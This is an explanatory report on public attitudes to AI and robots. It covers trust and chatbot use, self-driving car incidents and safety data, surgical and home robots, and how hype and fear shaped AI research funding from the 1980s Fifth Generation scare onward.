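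Differences in attitude between men and women may explain how often they use AI, but not whether they use it at all. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. By 2026 that gap had almost closed, though women remained more negative about AI. Men are still more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%), but they are also more likely to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% against 25%). Usefulness could therefore explain the gap in daily use as well as attitudes could. Chatbots may be more useful to men because men and women do different jobs, and some jobs have more tasks that a chatbot can help with.

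Positive attitudes and higher use do go together among Asian Americans. Seventy per cent use chatbots, compared with about half or fewer of other groups, and they are the only group in which more people expect AI to have a positive effect on them than a negative one. The pattern remained after Pew controlled for gender, age, income and education. Pew interviewed its Asian respondents only in English, so the sample leaves out people who speak little English.

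### Using AI without trusting it

Some researchers call the gap between trust and use a "trust paradox". In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap in a survey of 1,008 Americans in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Each person read four short descriptions of AI systems. The researchers randomly varied what the system did (driving cars, flying armed drones, performing surgery, moderating social media or helping police with surveillance), how much control humans kept, how often it was correct, and who regulated it. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they supported using each system and how much they trusted it.

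Support was higher than trust, most clearly for police surveillance. In a second experiment to find out why, people who supported a system tended to agree that its benefits outweighed its risks, that later versions would be more trustworthy, that it was efficient, and that they would miss out if others used it and they didn't. These are only correlations, and someone who already supports a technology is likely to agree with most statements in its favour.

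The experiment also measured support for a technology rather than people's own use of it. Approving of police surveillance is different from relying on a chatbot to plan a holiday, and people may support a system they don't trust if courts and journalists will monitor it. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll offers more direct evidence. It found that 51% of Americans had used AI for research and 21% trusted it most of the time or more, so at least 30% had used it for research without trusting it that much.

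People can distrust AI and still use it without contradicting themselves. A person can use a chatbot to find the name of a half-remembered film, see at once whether the answer is right, and lose nothing if it is wrong. Trust matters more when a mistake is harmful or hard to notice, and whether people are careful enough in those cases is a separate question.

### Does knowing less about AI make people keener?

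*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. In the same paper, 64% of 301 people asked online expected the opposite, and all 36 executives asked at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

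In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and data. They then saw a report written by ChatGPT and rated how much they would use such a program for four writing assignments, from 1 ("would not use") to 5 ("would submit its work as written"). Students who answered ten more questions correctly tended to give ratings about half a point lower. Two-fifths of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the statistical significance of the result.

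Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A love poem written by AI impresses someone who assumes that only a being with feelings could write one, but it is less amazing to someone who knows that the program predicts likely words from examples. In their fifth study, people who knew less about AI were more interested in AI products, even though they thought AI less capable and feared its effect on humanity more. In the final study, people who knew less were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as emotion, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that don't, such as calculation.

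The first study compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm for AI in those with more AI expertise. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the study measured expertise by things like AI job titles and online programming activity, which show how many specialists a country has rather than what ordinary people know. Adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy also shrank the link by about 40%.

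Only the third study asked about past use of real products. Among 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, those who knew less about AI reported using five kinds of AI tool more often. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) split the results by type of tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the predicted share of people who had never used one rose only from 27% among those with very low knowledge to 35% among those with very high knowledge, a difference that may be due to chance. For image generators, scheduling tools, website builders and health apps, it rose from 50% to 82%. The link for writing assistants became statistically significant with the original study's adjustments, so knowledge may have some effect there too, but that result is unstable.

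Careless answers could produce much of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random scores badly on a knowledge test and also reports having used any given tool 80% of the time, because four of the five answers about each tool mean that the person has used it. Only about a quarter to a third of the sample reported using each of the less popular tools, so a few careless people would raise those figures a lot among low scorers. About two-thirds had used a writing assistant, so random clicking would change that figure much less. The link remained after Tully and colleagues adjusted for a test of general knowledge, which careless people would also fail. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

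*Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the researchers' summary for marketers, overstates the evidence in its title, because six of the seven studies measured willingness or preference rather than adoption. The studies are fairly good evidence that knowing little about AI does not put people off using it, but weaker evidence that it leads them to use AI more.

### The word "AI" on a product

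Describing a product as using AI can make people less willing to buy it. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu tested this in experiments published in 2024, with more than 1,000 American adults in total. In one experiment, everyone read the same description of a smart television, except that one group's version included the words "artificial intelligence". That group was less likely to say they would buy it. The effect was stronger for products and services whose failure could be expensive or dangerous, such as medical devices and financial services. The researchers found that mentioning AI reduced emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt about relying on the product.

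These experiments measured intentions, and shoppers can't avoid AI if every television in the shop is labelled with it. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) measured actual purchases in a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to get a sales call from a human or a voice chatbot. The chatbots sold as much as experienced staff when customers did not know they were talking to a machine. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew were more abrupt and thought the caller less knowledgeable, even though the chatbot followed the same script.

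This is strong evidence that knowing a caller is a machine can change behaviour, since the disclosure was randomly assigned and the customers were spending their own money. But the customers had not asked for the call and could end it at any time. The experiment also took place before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so the effect may be smaller now.

### Where opinion makes a difference

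People are less free to act on their opinion at work. In 2000, Viswanath Venkatesh and Fred Davis followed staff at four organisations that were introducing new software, which was compulsory at two of them. The expectations of bosses and colleagues directly affected people's intention to use the software only where it was compulsory. AI at work seems to follow a similar pattern. In 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that chatbots could help with, such as teaching and accounting. Among those whose employers encouraged chatbots, 83% had used one, compared with 47% of the others. The gaps between demographic groups were also smaller where employers encouraged use. Employers with enthusiastic staff or suitable work were probably more likely to encourage chatbots, but a 36-point difference is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone.

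Opinion also matters little when AI is added to something people already use. Sixty per cent of Americans told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results, more than use chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure. Avoiding the summaries takes more effort than reading them. Michel and Siegrist (2026) point out in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* that companies don't usually disclose that they use AI, so customers may not know that it helped make a decision about them.

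People become more selective about using AI as the stakes rise. A literature review in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* found that people had more confidence in AI for simple or low-risk tasks, such as sorting data, than for health care or criminal justice. Even so, 20% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll said they had asked AI for medical advice. Most Americans resist relying on it alone. Asked to imagine an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% still wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI.

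Some experiments have found algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a program after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person. In others, people relied more on advice about numerical estimates when they thought it came from a program. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that they don't support a simple story of aversion. How much people rely on AI depends partly on the kind of task and how the AI is presented.

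Distrust is therefore most likely to reduce use when people can see that AI is involved, have an easy alternative and would suffer serious consequences from a mistake. These conditions hold for a customer choosing between a human and an AI financial adviser, but not for an office worker whose company has built a chatbot into its email program. Personal, entirely optional uses remain rare. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to look for information, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Low demand may explain the last two figures as well as distrust does, because many people who like AI don't want a machine as a friend.

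## How have public views affected the spread of robots and self-driving cars?

Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in a self-driving car, yet driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Public fear can slow the spread of a machine by keeping customers away or leading officials and investors to withdraw support. For self-driving cars, officials and investors have mattered more than customers so far, because a taxi company needs only the minority of people who are willing to ride.

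### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee who was supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber stopped testing immediately, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test. Uber resumed small-scale testing on public roads that December and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

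AAA, the American drivers' club, had been asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) gives the figures from before and after the crash. Later figures come from Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

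| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the crash | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

A ten-point rise in fear in four months is too large to be chance in surveys of about a thousand people, and the timing suggests that bad news caused it. The Uber death may not have been the only cause. Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) also cites a second death that March, in a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs a driver to watch the road. Fear had been higher in early 2017, before either death, so the crashes reversed an earlier decline.

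The effect lasted at least a year, since Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) still reported that more than seven in ten were afraid. The largest jump in the table, thirteen points between 2022 and 2023, did not follow a crash as famous as the one in Tempe. Something else, perhaps a steady run of stories about Tesla, can evidently raise the figure just as much.

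Hardly anyone could buy a driverless ride in 2018, so public fear could not have made Uber lose passengers. The governor suspended the tests before AAA carried out its April survey. The death itself gave officials enough reason to act, though they may well have anticipated public anger too.

### Good news, bad news and willingness to ride

Experiments can isolate the effect of information better than AAA's surveys can. Anania, Rice and colleagues (2018) gave people positive or negative information about driverless vehicles in two studies, reported in *The effects of positive and negative information on consumers’ willingness to ride*. Positive information made people more willing to ride, and negative information made them less willing. Indians were more willing than Americans, and the information affected the two nationalities differently.

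Brown University researchers ran an experiment within surveys of 500 Rhode Islanders and 1,000 Americans to test how press coverage affects interest in riding in self-driving cars. According to The Policy Lab's *Will you let a robot give you a ride?*, only 28% had any interest in riding. Positive press left opinions unchanged, while press about the technology's downsides reduced interest further. Because so few people were interested to begin with, positive press had far more room to change opinions than negative press did, so the limits of the answer scale can't explain the difference.

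A third experiment, *Effect of autonomous vehicle-related eWOM on (fe)males' attitude and perceived risk*, varied the tone of online comments. Positive and negative comments produced similar attitudes, but people who saw a mixture thought the cars were riskiest, perhaps because disagreement makes a technology look unproven. Together, the experiments suggest that bad news can put people off and that good news does not reliably counter this. All three measured what people said after reading, not whether they later used a self-driving car.

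The Brown researchers also surveyed people in Providence, where a small self-driving shuttle with an attendant on board offered free rides in 2019 and 2020. About four in five people familiar with the shuttle were interested in riding it. The Policy Lab concludes that pilot projects may build more support than information campaigns. That may be right, but many of these respondents answered while sitting in the shuttle, so they had already chosen to ride. They were also judging a slow vehicle with an attendant, while the national survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general.

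### Riders and their neighbours

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. Of those surveyed, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable in one, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Riding probably reassures some people, but nervous people are also less likely to order a ride.

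Batur and Pendyala found much the same in a larger survey that spring, reported in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*. About 25% of respondents would be comfortable riding alone, and 74% wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong. Trust also depends on the task. In 2026, the market-research firm J.D. Power found that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% for transporting children.

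These figures are less alarming for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because it doesn't need most Americans as customers. It serves only some cities, and 7% of American adults is about 19 million people. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened during 2026, even as more of them would consider using it.

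San Francisco offers the clearest sign that public opinion can shift in places where self-driving cars operate. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) found that support for driverless passenger service among the city's voters rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. Among supporters, 30% cited safer driving as their reason. GrowSF is a political advocacy group, but its question was neutral and its latest sample was a respectable 802 voters. Fear of the cars fell only seven points nationally between AAA's 2023 and 2025 surveys, so a national trend is unlikely to account for the whole change. Residents' growing exposure to the cars may have contributed, but so may the departure of Waymo's main rival, which had a worse record.

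In a later San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Among progressives, 25% were favourable, compared with 54% of moderates. A former city transport chief attributed progressive suspicion partly to concern for drivers' jobs, which a good safety record would not relieve.

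The same cars are less popular in Los Angeles. In *Rise of the Machines*, a USC Schaeffer Center survey of 1,280 county residents in spring 2026, only 9% rated driverless cars safe from accidents, compared with 12% for services such as Uber and 27% for private cars. But 21% of women considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver. Some passengers may therefore choose a robotaxi because it has no driver, even if they doubt that it drives safely. Only 5% of residents had used one in the past year. The county has about ten million people, so most see the cars less often than San Franciscans do.

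### How Cruise lost its permit and its funding

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to run paid driverless service around the clock, despite objections from the city's fire chief and transport officials. Activists were already disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A GrowSF poll a month later found that half the city's voters opposed the service, but both companies continued to operate.

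On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it saw video only up to the first stop, while Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. They also blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report on the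 crash, and paid a $500,000 fine.

The sequence of events suggests that how the companies dealt with regulators mattered more than public hostility. Opposition had been strong for months while both companies kept their permits, and Waymo continued operating in the same city after Cruise lost its permit. But no Waymo car had dragged a person underneath it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Cruise's dishonesty from that of its unsafe software.

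Public reaction played a larger part in what followed. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted driverless service nationwide, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. It lost its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff before the end of the year. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise's fourteen months without a driverless service had helped Waymo pull ahead. GM might have been more patient if the public had been calmer, but its stated reasons were commercial.

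GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes San Francisco's earlier scepticism partly to incidents involving Cruise. By the time of the 2023 poll, Cruise cars had blocked emergency vehicles, and one had collided with a fire engine that August. The October crash can't explain the poll's results because it happened a few weeks later.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about three crashes involving serious injury or death, while average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

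The injury figure for human drivers is adjusted upward because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Deaths are too rare for a confident comparison. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would average only about three over the same distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion in its independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed incidents too minor for a human to report, then compared 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 with police records. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin,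 where the sample was small.

Despite these numbers, California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt or hit at the construction site, but it stopped freeway rides in every market. This was its second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

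Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% reduction is not evidence about freeway driving. Driving into a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash, though it could kill a road worker the next time. A video of the police incident had spread widely online, which may have put pressure on the DMV. But the DMV's condition for lifting the ban is technical. It requires proof that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

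Opposition in cities has focused on cars obstructing streets and on jobs. During a power cut in December 2025, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco, and in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve them by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The city held a hearing, and in July 2026 Congressman Kevin Mullin, with the mayor's support, proposed federal rules on emergency hotlines and on keeping robotaxis away from emergency scenes, GrowSF reported. In Boston, which had no robotaxi service, city councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every self-driving car, and the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, backed them.

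Vandals have destroyed Waymo's self-driving cars without stopping its service for long. A crowd burned one in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024. Protesters burned several in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Waymo temporarily withdrew from the area. Those protests were about immigration raids, so the fires there are weak evidence of what residents thought of robotaxis.

### Does caution cost lives?

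If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, every year of delay may lead to more road deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over thirty years in every case they examined, across many assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. In some cases it saved over half a million more.

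The cars would save few lives at first. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so if cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would save about 400 lives a year. The large totals come later and depend on the assumptions that millions of people switch and that the cars improve faster once they are on the road. The calculation also assumes that the cars are 10% safer, which regulators have to establish. RAND researchers had themselves estimated in 2016 that proving a lower death rate could take hundreds of millions of test miles.

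Releasing self-driving cars early could also reduce the number of lives they save later. If a preventable death leads the public to reject the cars, or a state to suspend them, fewer people will switch to them. The Uber and Cruise crashes each took a major developer's cars off the road. Such setbacks would have to be severe to cancel gains as large as those RAND estimated, but they weaken the case for releasing a car that is barely better than a human driver.

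Supporters of caution also argue that it produces better evidence. California has required companies to report test crashes since 2014, and the federal government has done so since 2021. Without those reports, neither Waymo nor IIHS could have made its comparison. IIHS says the rules are still too weak because companies don't have to disclose how many miles they drive. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but its rivals' crash rates remain unknown. No study shows how much public fear contributed to these reporting rules, but Texans in a June 2026 poll wanted stronger safety standards even though they supported the cars (Ardary, *Poll*, 2026). Some critics want a higher standard than human driving. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unacceptable.

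There is little evidence that fear has been the main cause of delay in self-driving cars so far. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, and it spent most of those eleven years making the cars work. The argument that delay does harm is stronger now that two analyses show large reductions in crashes on city streets, though it is weaker for freeways.

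### Surgical robots

Surgical robots spread through hospitals even though people disliked the idea of them. In surveys from the 2010s, Europeans rated their comfort with an operation by a robot at only about 3 out of 9. But a surgeon at a console moves the arms of the best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. Hospitals and surgeons decide whether to buy one, and a patient usually hears about it from a doctor who already uses it.

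Hospital advertising gave patients a flattering picture of robotic surgery. In a study published in 2011, Linda Jin, Marty Makary and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University examined the websites of 400 randomly chosen American hospitals. Of these, 41% described robotic surgery. Among those that did, 86% claimed it was clinically superior, 32% claimed better cancer control, 73% used pictures or text from the manufacturer, and none mentioned any risks.

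The evidence was much weaker. Jason Wright and colleagues (2013) compared robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery among 264,758 women who had their wombs removed for non-cancerous conditions. The share of operations done with robots rose from 0.5% in 2007 to 9.5% in 2010. Complication rates were about the same, at 5.5% for robotic and 5.3% for keyhole surgery, but robotic operations cost about $2,200 more each. In 2016, 16 years after American regulators first cleared the da Vinci robot, a randomised trial in Brisbane found that men had similar urinary and sexual function twelve weeks after robotic and open surgery for prostate cancer.

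Medical authorities responded slowly. In 2013, the president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists warned women that no good data showed robotic hysterectomy was better than cheaper keyhole methods. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in February 2019 that nobody had established that surgical robots were safe and effective for breast removal or for preventing or treating cancer. A randomised trial of 631 women with early cervical cancer had just found that 86% of those who had keyhole surgery, some of it robotic, were alive and free of disease after four and a half years, compared with 96.5% of those who had open surgery.

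The advertising's role in the spread of surgical robots is less certain. Danil Makarov and colleagues (2011) found that hospitals which bought a robot between 2001 and 2005 later did about 29 more prostate removals a year, while numbers fell slightly at other hospitals. The robot may have attracted patients, but hospitals that expected more patients also had more reason to buy one. Later trials have found modest benefits for some operations, so the complaint is that hospitals promised advantages before anyone had shown them.

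### Robots at home

People say they want home robots more often than they buy them, unless the robot is cheap and does one job. The American company iRobot sold tens of millions of home robots, mostly Roomba vacuum cleaners, although competition drove it into bankruptcy in December 2025. Sociable robots have sold much worse. In 2015, the Japanese company SoftBank's first 1,000 Pepper robots for consumers sold out in a minute, but wider demand was weak, and the company paused production in 2020 after making about 27,000.

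Care robots show the same gap in Japan, a country famous for its friendly fictional robots. A 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions found that only about 10% had introduced any care robot. The anthropologist James Wright, who spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three kinds, found that they often created work, because staff had to move, clean and supervise them. Care homes are unlikely to buy robots that save no labour, even if residents like them.

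Humanoid robots now attract far more attention than sales, and some demonstrations have made them look more independent than they are. In October 2025, the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid, at $20,000. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried one, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it through every chore. 1X told buyers that its staff could take over remotely for tasks Neo didn't know how to do, but people who saw only short clips could easily have missed this.

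That December, at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized", one of the company's Optimus robots knocked over bottles of water, raised its hands to its head as if removing a headset, and fell backwards. It was most likely copying an operator who had taken off a headset. At the CES technology show in January 2026, an engineer controlled Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas remotely, the Associated Press reported. Remote control is a normal way to test a robot's body and to collect examples for training its software. In a home, it also means that a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras, and someone who had seen only the demonstration would have had no reason to consider this before ordering.

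## Have hype and fear changed the funding of AI research?

Funders rarely consult the public when they set research budgets. Governments paid for most AI research until the 2010s, and companies and their investors pay for most of it now. Hype and fear can therefore change funding by persuading a fairly small number of officials, legislators, donors or fund managers. The best-documented case began in Japan.

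### The Fifth Generation scare

In October 1981 the Japanese government presented plans for a roughly ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The project's institute opened in Tokyo in 1982 with around 40 young engineers on loan from computer companies. Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles, and many Americans were ready to believe that computers would be next.

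Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made Japan's Fifth Generation computer project famous in the United States with their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They thought America was two or three years ahead, but warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, 1983). They expected the first country with such computers to dominate the world economy, and wanted the United States to set up a national laboratory. Feigenbaum also had a financial interest, because he had helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which sold the kind of software he wanted the government to support. Both companies later won government contracts to develop it.

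John McCarthy, the AI researcher who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book that year and thought the alarm was overdone. He expected the Japanese to succeed in building faster machines, which took ordinary engineering, but doubted they could make them intelligent on schedule, which required scientific discoveries. When he visited the Tokyo institute, he learned that nobody there was working on common sense. McCarthy suspected that journalists had tired of the energy crisis and wanted a new threat. He also warned that a single government plan might reward the researchers with the best political skills. He preferred grants for projects that researchers proposed themselves, which would have suited a scientist like him, but his doubts about Japan's timetable proved correct.

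Several governments responded with programmes of their own, and American companies formed a joint research firm, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

| Programme | Began | Approximate size | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | $400 million over ten years | Government |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years | Government and industry |
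| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | 1.5 billion ecus (the euro's forerunner) in its first phase | Half public, half industry |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | Government |
| MCC, United States | 1983 | $300 million over eight years | Member companies |

Only part of this money went to AI, because the programmes also covered chips and ordinary software. ESPRIT was also a response to the strength of American companies such as IBM.

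Historians know the origins of the American programme best. It was started by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research with possible military uses. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) tells the programme's history from interviews and internal documents. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before it was finished, and the historians never got full access to the agency's records.

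Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money before anyone worried about Japan, and had made a larger budget a condition of taking the job in 1979. When DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, asked for ideas in 1981, Kahn proposed a big increase in computer research, just as Japan was announcing its project. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, gave Japanese competition as the reason for the spending. A draft from May 1983 cited the Soviet Union instead.

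Cooper and Kahn both went to Japan and came back thinking that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path, but they still used the Japanese threat to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had made the trip to collect material for the argument. The tactic worked well in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

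The scare over Japan began before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. American companies began planning MCC early in 1982, and Kahn was citing Japan months before the book came out. The book, and Feigenbaum's testimony to a House committee, probably increased the alarm. Roland and Shiman consider it futile to guess whether DARPA would have got its money without Japan, because Reagan was already raising defence spending and Kahn believed that chips, computers and AI were all about to improve. Fear of Japan explains why Congress agreed so readily more clearly than it explains why DARPA asked for the money.

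Officials held this fear, and there is little sign that they were following public opinion. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group founded in the early 1980s, objected that the programme would produce "killer robots". But according to Roland and Shiman, its opposition raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, where a machine that could fight by itself seemed useful.

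### Why the promised machines never came

Much of the new money depended on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. An expert system has a knowledge base of facts and rules and an inference engine that works out what follows from them. In a program that configures computers, one rule might be to add a cabinet if the customer orders another disk drive and the current cabinet is full. Programmers known as knowledge engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down their reasoning as rules, and corrected the rules whenever the program made a mistake.

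Expert systems worked well enough to cause excitement. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into working configurations, and estimated that it saved $40 million a year. DARPA had much more ambitious plans, and promised Congress a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a program for planning naval battles. Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA planned for 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second.

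*ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that the faster computers did arrive, but expert systems could not use them. The review attributes this partly to the labour of turning human knowledge into rules. The 475 rules of MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections, had taken twenty person-years to write. At that rate, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

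DARPA had hoped to avoid this by paying Teknowledge and IntelliCorp for tools that could work with any subject, but neither company delivered what it had promised. Large sets of rules were also hard to understand and maintain. In 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, wrote that nobody yet had a theory of how to organise knowledge so that bigger systems stayed understandable.

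*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the computing historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how companies bought software to replace experts and then had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford.

By then AI was already losing funding. In 1985 Congress passed a law that forced cuts in the federal deficit. Reagan protected his missile-defence programme from the resulting spending cuts, so other military research, including Strategic Computing, lost more. In September 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist who doubted that expert systems rested on any general principles, took over DARPA's computing office. On one trip to California he had project leaders justify their funding in fifteen minutes or less. He told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no further support for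 their tools when their contracts ran out. DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle project at the end of that year. Over the same period, cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for expensive machines built to run AI software.

Drew McDermott of Yale had warned of such a collapse at a conference in 1984, saying that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". He described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, AI companies went bankrupt and researchers renamed their projects to escape the stigma. He noted that some people already called this prospect the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Because he gave the warning while money was still pouring in, it is good evidence that the promises themselves put the field at risk. But the deficit law and the cheaper computers would have hurt AI companies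 even if nobody had exaggerated.

DARPA kept spending on computers despite the budget cuts, putting just over $1 billion into Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. From the late 1980s, it shifted its effort to faster machines for scientific calculation, a goal the White House adopted with a request for $638 million for the 1992 budget. Roland and Shiman complain that Congress never asked what had happened to the goal of building thinking machines.

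Funding driven by hype did produce some useful work. The speech-recognition projects met or exceeded their ambitious targets, and the American military used one of the programme's planning tools to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director said that this tool alone had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

### Was there an earlier winter?

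Many histories say that AI went through an early cycle of hype and collapse. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The program simulated the perceptron, a machine loosely modelled on nerve cells. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy was already paying for Rosenblatt's work, so the headlines did not lead to the original grant, but they gave the public and future critics a very high standard by which to judge his work.

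In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation. In 1966 an official committee reported that machine translation was making poor progress, and the American government stopped funding it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. In the usual account, his report destroyed British support for AI and made American funders more sceptical, which caused a first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980.

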